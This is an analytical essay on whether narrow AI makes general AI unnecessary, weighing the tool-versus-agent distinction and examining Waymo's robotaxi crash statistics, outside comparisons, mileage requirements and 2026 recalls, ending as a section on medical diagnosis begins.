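# Whether narrow AI in driving, diagnosis and forecasting makes general intelligence unnecessary

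## The argument and its terms

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) does one task or works in one field, such as playing chess, reading chest X-rays or forecasting rainfall. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most of the intellectual tasks that people do, including tasks it wasn't built for. The field has pursued human-level intelligence for some 70 years (Taipei Times, 2025), but for decades its best results were programs like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and later AlphaFold, Google's predictor of protein structures, each better than any person at one task. The large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals then made general intelligence look closer, because they work in plain language and give at least a plausible answer to most questions.

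The record of the narrow systems has given rise to an argument that the general kind is superfluous. On this view specialised AI already drives, diagnoses and predicts better than experts do, and it does so as a tool, with no aims that could put it at odds with its owners. People who hold the view rarely lay out the reasoning in full. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Narrow systems outperform human experts in driving, medical diagnosis and prediction.
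2. These systems are not agents.
3. What holds in these three fields holds for the other work people want from AI.
4. So general intelligence is unnecessary.
5. Systems that people treat as tools pose little danger.

The case based on driving, diagnosis and forecasting combines two arguments. The first is that nobody needs AGI, because narrow AI has succeeded in these three fields and other work resembles them. This argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are agents. The second is that the systems are safe because they are tools, regardless of how well they perform. A person could accept either argument without the other, believing that narrow AI covers all useful work but that a fleet of driverless lorries is dangerous, or that tools are perfectly safe but too limited to stop at. The practical advice that usually accompanies the case, to build narrow AI and leave AGI alone, depends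 on both arguments.

The argument depends mostly on the step from three fields to everything else. The physicist Anthony Aguirre supports that step about as strongly as anyone has in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, engineers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. The restriction to discrete, well-defined tasks matters because, while chess comes with a score, parents, teachers and ministers would not agree on one for running a school.

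### Narrow or general, tool or agent

A narrow AI system can be highly capable. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a taxonomy by Morris and colleagues that grades performance and generality separately. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, ranks as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", a grade for systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The general systems of around 2024 reach only "Emerging", the lowest grade of AGI. The next grade, "Competent", requires a system to match the median skilled adult across most tasks.

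*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow systems as ones that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure to maintain their performance when the context or specification changes even a little. Deep Blue would need a redesign to sort mail, whereas a cook who takes a job as a driver needs lessons. Aguirre distinguishes narrow systems from general-purpose ones by their predictability. A chess program may find a move that no human foresaw, but it will only play chess, so its scope and behaviour are predictable even when its results are not. General-purpose systems can surprise their makers in all three.

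General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, sit between narrow AI and AGI. A model is general-purpose if its developers trained it on broad data and people can use it for many tasks, whether or not it counts as AGI. Some people call language models narrow because they are trained on a single task, predicting words. Aguirre thinks this is misleading, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities that a fairly general system results.

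Narrow AI here means a system that its makers built or tuned for one task or field and that is not usable far outside it. This definition matters for the first premise. If a hospital gets good diagnoses from a general-purpose model, the result is not evidence of what narrow AI can do. A general-purpose model that a company has tuned for radiology, and that is now little use elsewhere, does count as narrow. But somebody had to build the general model first, so the tuned model's success is hard to use as support for an argument against building general systems.

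Whether AGI seems unnecessary depends partly on how it is defined, so anyone who calls it unnecessary should say which definition they mean. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes to measure this with the test batteries psychologists use on people. Aguirre's "full" AGI does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, a standard that, as he says, no human meets. It is much easier to argue that the world can manage without Aguirre's version than without a machine that matches an educated adult, because a great deal of paid work consists of what educated adults do.

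The range of things a system can do is separate from who acts on its output. A tool gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the action to that person. An agentic system chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without approval of each step. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard meaning of "agent" in wider use. They contrast OpenAI's emphasis on systems that accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf with Anthropic's emphasis on language models that direct their own process and use of software tools. They treat agency as a matter of degree, along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time.

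Human-in-the-loop arrangements restrain a system that would otherwise act on its own by requiring a person to review or approve an output before it takes effect. They work only if the person knows when to step in. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

The taxonomy by Morris and colleagues keeps the two questions apart as well. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it grades autonomy as a separate dimension of how people and systems interact, and does not make it a condition of being general. All four combinations exist:

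| | Tool: a person acts on the output | Agentic: the system acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A weather model computes a forecast, and an airline decides whether to cancel the flight | A driverless car steers and brakes towards a destination, with nobody approving each manoeuvre |
| **General** | A question-answering chatbot takes questions on law, cookery or code, and the reader decides what to do | A general software agent takes a goal, then searches the web, writes and runs programs and sends messages to reach it |

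The bottom row does not require AGI, because current general-purpose models are enough to fill it. The driverless car is a problem for the argument, which lists driving as the first of its three fields. A driverless car chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, so it is an agent on the ordinary definition, contrary to the premise that these systems are not agents. A defender can reply that "agent" should mean something stronger, such as a system that forms its own goals. That position is possible, but it needs an argument, and it gives up the everyday meaning of "tool" that the safety claim relies on.

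Systems can also move between the columns. Aguirre notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping other software around it, so a chatbot that drafts an email today may send it tomorrow with no change to the underlying model. He uses "AGI" to mean autonomous general intelligence, which places it in the right-hand column, and he locates the danger where high autonomy, generality and intelligence meet. His argument against AGI is therefore about very capable systems in the bottom right cell, not chatbots that only provide information.

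"Outperform" and "danger" also need defining. A claim that a system outperforms experts compares it with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. The result depends heavily on whether those people are specialists or beginners, rested or tired, and working with or without their usual information. The comparison also holds only within the system's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and cases for which designers intended it and regulators approved it. Outside that domain, and sometimes inside it, there may be distribution shift, a difference between the cases used in training and those encountered in use. A standard example is an X-ray reader trained on images from one hospital's machines and then used in another hospital.

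The fear that dominates debate about AGI is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. A system can be nearly free of that risk and still hurt people. *Keep the Future Human* compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to argue that being a tool does not make a thing safe, only not inherently unsafe. "Tools pose little danger" might therefore mean that they are unlikely to escape control, which is plausible, or that they are unlikely to do much harm of any kind, which is a much stronger claim.

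### What it means for narrow AI to suffice

"Narrow AI suffices" can mean at least four things, and people slide between them.

In the most modest sense, general intelligence is unnecessary for a task if a narrow system does that task well enough. A hospital that wants to find tumours on mammograms, for example, may need only a system that finds them well. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in an older, undated post that a machine need not have general intelligence to drive, although one with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to. Crash records, clinical trials and forecast scores can show whether a narrow system is good enough in each field, but they cannot establish anything broader.

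A much larger claim is that enough narrow systems could together do every task worth doing. A commenter on the forum post *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* comes close to this, arguing that good narrow AI could also deliver almost everything specific that we can imagine AGI delivering, from regenerative medicine to better methods of geoengineering. This argument depends heavily on the word "specific", because once somebody has named a task, somebody can collect data for it and train a system. That leaves the tasks nobody has named yet, and the work of deciding which tasks to attempt and combining the results.

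A program could send each problem to the right specialist system. But real problems often need several kinds of knowledge at once, and either that program must combine them, in which case it begins to look general itself, or people must. Relying on people may be perfectly acceptable, but the full claim is then about narrow AI plus a large amount of human labour, and a fair comparison with AGI would have to count that labour against narrow AI.

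A third meaning does not require equal results. Narrow AI might deliver less than AGI and still be the better choice, because it brings most of the benefit at a small part of the risk. People who argue this way have to show that the benefits we'd forgo matter less than the danger we'd avoid, but not that specialised programs can do everything. *Keep the Future Human* reasons like this when it says that closing off AGI still leaves "a lot of powerful AI". On this reading, the case for narrow AI depends on an estimate of how dangerous AGI would be. The higher someone puts that danger, the more benefit they will give up to avoid it, and someone who puts it near zero has no reason to give up even a modest gain. The case also depends on the safety half of the argument, since it holds only if the narrow systems are themselves fairly safe.

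Finally, "suffices" can be a forecast that nobody will bother to build AGI because narrow systems will serve so well. This is a claim about what companies and governments will do, and it does not follow from any of the others. Firms build many things the world could do without. A company or government that expected AGI to bring a profit or an advantage over a rival would still want it, even if humanity could get by with specialised tools.

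People often use evidence for one reading of the argument to support another. A study in which an image reader beats radiologists supports a claim about that task. In debates about whether to build AGI, people cite such a study to support claims about all useful work or about relative risk, though it contains no evidence on either. The comparisons with drivers, doctors and forecasters that come next test the modest reading, which is about individual tasks. Extending the claim to all useful work requires evidence about other kinds of jobs, and judging the trade-off requires an account of how narrow systems do harm and of what the alternatives to AGI could deliver.

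### Who argues this way, and why

The argument appeals to people who agree on little else. Some think AGI is so remote that worrying about it wastes attention. Others think there is more money in specialised applications. A third group expects AGI soon, fears it, and wants narrow tools instead.

Don Howard, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, is a clear example of the first attitude, and he makes the argument as a forecast. His blog post *Apocalyptomania* answered a speech that Elon Musk gave to American state governors in 2017. Howard saw companies doing only specialised work: Tesla and Waymo on self-driving cars, Google on translation, and IBM on medical diagnosis. He also mistakenly credited Microsoft with DeepMind's Go program. "No one is trying to build an all-encompassing, universal, AI", he wrote, because the market demanded domain-specific systems and a universal one offered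 no advantage in efficiency or cost.

The forecast was already wrong when it was made. Aguirre points out that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all aimed from the start to develop AGI, and the first two were already at work when Musk gave his speech. Later developments have also weakened the point about cost. A company that trains one general-purpose model can sell it to programmers, translators and call centres, spreading the expense over many uses. This is the kind of economic advantage that Howard said did not exist.

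He also had a reason that did not depend on what companies were doing. He observed that most people are bad at most things, such as driving, playing the piano or slam-dunking a basketball, and took this as proof that specialised intelligence is almost always better. The observation is fair, but the inference is weak. Human specialists start out as general learners, so a pianist could have trained as a surgeon instead.

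*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument more carefully. It denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way, rejects the popular definitions of AGI, and favours measuring intelligence by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This is a serious challenge to the concept of AGI, but less clearly a defence of narrow AI, because a machine that could learn any new skill faster than a person would hardly be narrow in the sense of having to be rebuilt for each new job.

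By mid-2023, Howard had changed his position. In *AI vs The Bomb*, he accepted that developers named AGI as their goal, but objected that none of them had the faintest idea what it meant and that no urgent moral purpose called for it. This position is stronger than his earlier claim that nobody was building AGI, which the facts contradicted, because it puts the burden on developers to give a good reason for building it.

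The sceptics of the 2010s based their confidence on a technical view that many computer scientists shared. They held that intelligence has many dimensions, rather than a single scale on which machines pass the mouse and the chimpanzee on the way to us. A program can excel on one dimension and have no ability on the others, so they argued that a victory at chess or Go is no evidence of how close AGI is. *Should we be afraid of AI?*, an essay from the middle of that decade, claimed both that machines were getting much better at human jobs and that "true AI" remained "utterly implausible". The sceptics' view is probably right about chess programs, but it does not settle when or whether AGI will come. Aguirre also says that intelligence has many dimensions, and concludes only that AI will be far beyond us in some respects while it lags in others.

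Andrew Ng, the Stanford researcher who co-founded Google Brain, approached narrow AI from a business perspective. He told Axios in October 2018 that the best algorithms were "one-trick ponies". The article's examples were programs that drive cars, read chest X-rays and translate languages, nearly the same list the argument still relies on. The consultancy Gartner put the business value already created at more than $1 trillion. Ng's rule of thumb was that AI could probably now automate almost anything a person does with less than a second of thought. The rule also implies a limit, because spotting a shadow on an X-ray may take a second, but working out what is wrong with a patient usually takes longer.

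Ng was advising companies on where to invest with the technology of 2018, and his advice did not imply that AGI would be useless if it arrived. He still thinks it is far off. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that AGI has become a term of hype and proposes a test to reduce the hype. A judge designs several days of undisclosed computer-based work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, and the machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Ng would welcome a result in which every system fails, because he expects that investors would calm down and engineers could get on with valuable applications that fall well short of AGI.

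In a February 2026 Fast Company interview, which PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reported, Ng put AGI decades away. However, he no longer expects a collection of single-task systems in the meantime. The interview's opening summary, as reposted in QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), names agentic systems that automate workflows as the industry's next phase. Ng's present view thus supports the claim that business can do without AGI, but not the claim that the useful systems are not agents.

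The people who fear AGI start from the opposite forecast. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* is a forum post that followed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The post says six months would be nowhere near enough. Its writer suspects that provably aligning a self-improving AGI with human values is impossible, and wants development to shift towards powerful narrow AI. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that AGI might be only years away and urged governments to prevent it. These writers favour narrow AI because they think AGI is feasible, whereas Howard and Ng recommended it partly because they thought AGI was not. It is therefore inconsistent to accept both Howard and Ng's reassurance about timing and the other writers' case for acting.

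Some in this group also dispute the benefits that AGI's promoters claim. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argues in the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures for cancer more than any shortage of intelligence. If she is right, AGI would bring less to medicine than its makers promise. The same bottlenecks would also slow narrow AI, though, so her argument does not show that specialised systems are enough.

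Writers who fear AGI do not always ask for narrow systems either. Aguirre's "Tool AI" may include general-purpose AI that is competitive with humans, provided that human control is guaranteed. Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal to build advanced AI as a tool and Yoshua Bengio's more recent Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without acting, also restrict what a system does on its own but let it cover a wide range of subjects. These proposals belong in the lower left of the table with the chatbot. Driving is in the opposite corner, so success at it is poor evidence for them.

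## Self-driving cars: how they work and how they compare with human drivers

Most of the public evidence that machines can drive better than people comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that it offered rides in 15 American metropolitan areas by November 2026. Engineers class its cars as Level 4 on a standard scale of driving automation, meaning that the system does all the driving without supervision, but only in certain places and conditions. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which would drive anywhere in any conditions. The driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars are mostly Level 2 and need an attentive person at the wheel, so their crashes are poor evidence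 of how safe Waymo's cars are.

### From sensors to steering

Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar, a laser instrument that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a component called the sensor fusion encoder, which combines the readings from all three over time. It produces a list identifying the objects around the car, along with embeddings, long strings of numbers that preserve details a list would lose. This component handles rapid reactions.

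A second, slower component processes camera images using a vision-language model, a network that has learned to relate pictures to words. Waymo trained the model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and tuned it on driving data to interpret rare or unfamiliar scenes. The company gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lanes may be clear, so a system that checked only for free space would drive on, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

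A decoder uses the output of both components to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. Separate onboard software then checks that path, which it can do partly because the system keeps an explicit record of objects and road layout. A single network that turned pixels directly into steering commands would give the checking software much less information.

The full models are too large to run in a car in real time. Waymo therefore trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large "teacher" models do, a process called distillation, and puts the students in the cars. Much of the training takes place in simulation, where the software receives rewards for good driving and penalties for bad. Another set of models, the "critic", searches records of real journeys for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the software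 on them, and tests the updated software in the simulator before releasing it.

Waymo built its newest simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Google DeepMind trained it on a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. Engineers can change the time of day or the weather in a scene by describing what they want in plain language. They can also test the driving software on events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

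When a car cannot interpret a situation, it can contact a remote worker, who supplies information about the surroundings. Waymo says that an independent audit nonetheless judged the cars autonomous. Futurism reported that the company's safety officer had faced hostile questions about its reliance on overseas workers. The crash figures reflect the performance of the cars and their remote helpers together.

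Waymo also limits where its cars drive. The cities in its safety figures get little or no snow, and it has offered freeway rides in only five markets. Within hours, it can restrict the cars further by changing the maps or keeping them off certain roads in bad weather.

### What the cars owe to general-purpose models

Waymo's finished system is narrow AI because it can only drive. But Waymo drew on general-purpose models to build it, using Gemini to interpret unusual scenes and Genie 3 to simulate them. Waymo explains that most companies train their simulators from scratch on their own road data, which limits the simulators to what those companies' cars have encountered. Knowledge of what a tornado or a burning lorry looks like has to come from other sources. Gemini and Genie 3 are not AGI, so Waymo's use of them does not show that driving needs AGI. It does, however, make Waymo a weaker example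 of specialised systems doing without general ones.

However, Waymo's cars gained a large advantage over human drivers without Gemini. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that researchers at Waymo compared the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The fleet had covered that distance by the end of 2023, and Google released Gemini only in December of that year. Waymo's description of its design does not show how much the general models have added since. They may matter most for expanding to new cities and handling unusual situations, which is what Waymo says it wants them for.

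### Waymo's crash record and the human baseline

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports rates 82% lower for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle and 95% lower for crashes with a serious injury or a death. The counts include crashes that somebody else caused and injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo car.

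Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because crashes are more common on dense city streets than in suburbs, they weight the human rate towards the districts where the taxis spend most of their time. They also raise the human count of injury crashes, since the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of such crashes never reach police records.

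That last correction raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and shows the same 82% reduction as the injury comparison.

The advantage varies a good deal with the kind of crash. At human rates, the fleet would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting others, but it does less to prevent others from hitting the car.

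### An outside check from the insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report any physical contact throughout that period, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported.

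The three researchers first removed duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads, occurred under manual control or were too trivial to count as crashes. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged 22% reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo cars with no driver accounted for 64 of them.

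Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200 over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo claims for its longer record. The study also supports the point about rear-end crashes, since Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

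The agreement is much weaker for individual cities. The IIHS figures here come from the institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
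| All areas in each study | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The two Austin results probably differ mainly because the institute had little data. Waymo began limited operation there in 2024, and the institute's data stop at the end of that year. With so few miles, one or two more or fewer crashes can turn a reduction into an increase, and the institute cautions that the sample was small. By June 2026 the cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 68. The columns also measure different outcomes, because the right column can include a crash that only dents a bumper and the left column cannot. The cars could in principle have had many minor collisions in Austin and few injuries, but that explanation is less likely.

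The gap in San Francisco is harder to dismiss, because Waymo drove 13.5 million miles there in 2024 alone. Part of it probably comes from the baseline. Waymo weights its human figures towards the busy streets where its taxis work. Its human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its figure for Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues compared the taxis with drivers across the whole urban area, many of them on easier roads. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests another cause, that police-reportability may not be a consistent measure across cities. The cars do better than human drivers under either method, but the size of their lead in San Francisco depends heavily on which one is used.

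### What the numbers can and cannot settle

Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death, while Waymo's cars had about 3. Luck can't explain the difference. If the cars were no safer than people, the chance of 3 or fewer such crashes would be less than one in a billion billion under the Poisson distribution, which statisticians usually use to model counts of rare events.

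The exact size of the reduction is less certain because it is based on only 3 crashes. On the same model, the 95% range is roughly 85% to 99%. The count may also rise a little, since Waymo lists the severity of a crash as unknown until it has the police report. But even 10 such crashes would be a reduction of 83%.

American drivers have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had two or three over all the miles they have driven, so even a record with none would not prove much. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not publish them as a separate category.

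Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive to settle the question. They started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet kills people at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it covers m miles without a death is e^(−rm). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than average, that chance must be no more than 5% at the average rate:

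e^(−rm) = 0.05, so m = 3.0 / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's total to June 2026 is just short of the required 275 million miles, but those miles must include no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who is to blame, so the death of a speeding driver who hit a stationary taxi would count. The average that Kalra and Paddock used also covers country roads and motorways, where speeds are high, while Waymo's published record covers city streets. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average. Passing the test would show only that the cars are no worse than average. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) estimates that proving they are safer across many environments would take billions of miles.

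The distance needed for a comparison with human drivers depends on how common the event is, so people who cite the RAND figure as a reason to doubt Waymo's whole record make the opposite mistake. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the same formula, only about 14 million miles without one are needed. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites the RAND paper to argue for measures other than side-by-side comparison. That is sound advice for deaths, but there is now plenty of data to compare injuries side by side.

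Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, made a version of the RAND calculation when Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, he calculated that at that pace Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match the average driver, and he called the company's claim to be saving lives hype. The fleet has since grown far faster than he assumed, so distance is no longer much of an obstacle. His second objection, that adding up miles over several years wrongly assumes no software update ever introduces a new defect, has held up better. The cars' trouble with school buses supports this objection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the faulty software began with a release of 20 August 2025 and ended with another on 5 November.

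### Better than which drivers?

Waymo supplies much of the evidence about itself, but it has limited room to distort its crash figures. The law requires it to report crashes, NHTSA can investigate gaps, and anyone can download the data. By contrast, Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues assessed the crashes themselves but divided by Waymo's mileage, so their study does not verify the mileage.

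Both comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo had too few freeway miles for a separate result, and its cars did not drive on freeways without a driver during the period the institute studied. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo could not adjust the human baseline for time of day because the official mileage data are annual averages.

The human baseline also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This makes it the right comparison for public health, since those people are on the road, but less suitable for the argument that narrow AI beats experts. A sober, attentive professional in a modern car would do better than the average driver, but nobody knows by how much. Waymo has simulated an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the hazard, but it cannot turn the results into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo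 also says that no public data on taxi drivers cover a wide enough range of crashes.

The closest thing to a test against professional drivers is an old study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which compared driverless cars in San Francisco with people driving for ride-hailing services such as Uber. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, but the data covered only about a million of Waymo's miles. This evidence is encouraging but much weaker than the evidence from comparisons with drivers in general.

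Koopman points out that the average American car is about 12 years old while Waymo's fleet is modern, so some of the difference might come from brakes and airbags instead of software. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the latest generation of cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

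Some critics still think it is unclear whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The journalist David Zipper answered "We Don't Know" in the headline of a Bloomberg article, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026). That is a fair answer for deaths, for freeways and for driverless cars in general, but the evidence is strong enough to say yes for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates.

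### Other operators

The claim that "AI drives better than people" is really a claim about Waymo's cars. Tesla and Amazon-owned Zoox also say their technology is safer than a human driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). But companies have to report only their crashes, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the miles driven. According to the IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

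*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. This comparison can show whether, for example, intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. It can't show whether driverless cars crash less often, because a company's cars could have a reassuring mix of crash types and still crash far too often.

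*Initial Indications* also includes an outside comparison of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi business, with human ride-hail drivers in the same city, based on mileage that Cruise had reported to California regulators. Cruise's cars crashed significantly more often. The company later shut down its programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo and Cruise had both built narrow systems for the same task on the same streets, so Waymo's success does not show that narrow driving systems succeed in general.

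### Where the system breaks

Waymo issued several recalls in 2026. Its recalls seldom require taking a car to a garage, because the company owns the fleet and can change the software or operating rules remotely.

On 20 April an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, it kept them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

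Freeway roadworks have caused more persistent trouble. In April six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that this happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated the software, arranged for more remote assistance, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

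*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. The company then narrowed its operating domain to reduce the risk, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the latest incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrections. Waymo suspended freeway rides across the country and recalled 4,488 vehicles.

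A second November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed the recall.

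Software updates have not always worked. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Koopman had already complained in June, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, that Waymo tended to try a quick fix first and issue a recall only when that failed, and he asked how many other quick fixes the public had never heard about.

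These incidents are consistent with the crash figures. The freeway incidents happened outside the domain those figures cover, and the flood and the hand signals are single events in hundreds of millions of miles. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile is still falling. People also drive into floodwater and past cones, and the recall filings on floods and roadworks don't give a human rate for comparison. But the incidents show a kind of risk that doesn't appear in an average. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, whereas every car in a fleet may share a fault, as the seven in the Bay Area apparently did on a single day. The Poisson calculation treats crashes as independent of one another, so it doesn't measure how bad a shared fault could be.

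### Do the failures call for general understanding?

A person would find most of these situations easy, even ones they had never met before. In one of the November incidents, a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars weave across a freeway with their lights on to slow everyone behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, remembers being confused by his first traffic break, but he used common sense and stayed behind the swerving police car. He had no training in traffic breaks, but he could work out what to do because he knew what police are for.

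The hand-signal crash was similar. A driver knows that an officer's order to stop still holds when a lorry blocks the view, because the officer is still standing there. In the flood, the car's sensors worked but the decision was wrong. Better cameras would not have helped much in either case. The software lacked an understanding of what the scene meant, which gives some support to the view that driving everywhere needs something closer to general intelligence.

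Specific repairs may still be enough. A car can follow a rule that a stop signal stays in force without understanding what a police officer is. Roadworks are harder to handle this way because cones, barriers and closures can be arranged in so many ways, and the June update did not prevent the autumn incidents. Drivers also meet roadworks and school buses all the time, in forms that differ enough that a repair for one does not cover the next.

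Adding general knowledge has not fully solved the problem either. Waymo already uses a Gemini-trained model to interpret unusual scenes. Around February 2026 it presented a simulation of a flooded street with furniture floating in it, and two months later one of its cars drove into a real flood. General intelligence also does not guarantee good driving. People have the common sense that the cars lack, but they have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile as the cars do.

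Waymo's most dependable remedy has been to avoid the situations its cars handle badly. It took them off flood-prone roads, and when changes to the software and operating rules failed to keep them out of closed lanes, it took them off freeways. A taxi company can still run a good service this way because it can decline journeys. But this inconveniences passengers who need the freeway, and a human driver has to be available to take them.

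## Medical diagnosis: image readers, language models and what trials show

A breast-screening programme can limit what its software has to do, much as a robotaxi company can turn down journeys that its cars handle badly. In Germany's programme, every woman has the same four X-rays, and radiologists always check them for signs of cancer. Emergency doctors, by contrast, cannot control which patients arrive or what is wrong with them. Developers have built narrow AI for screening and broader AI for emergency medicine.

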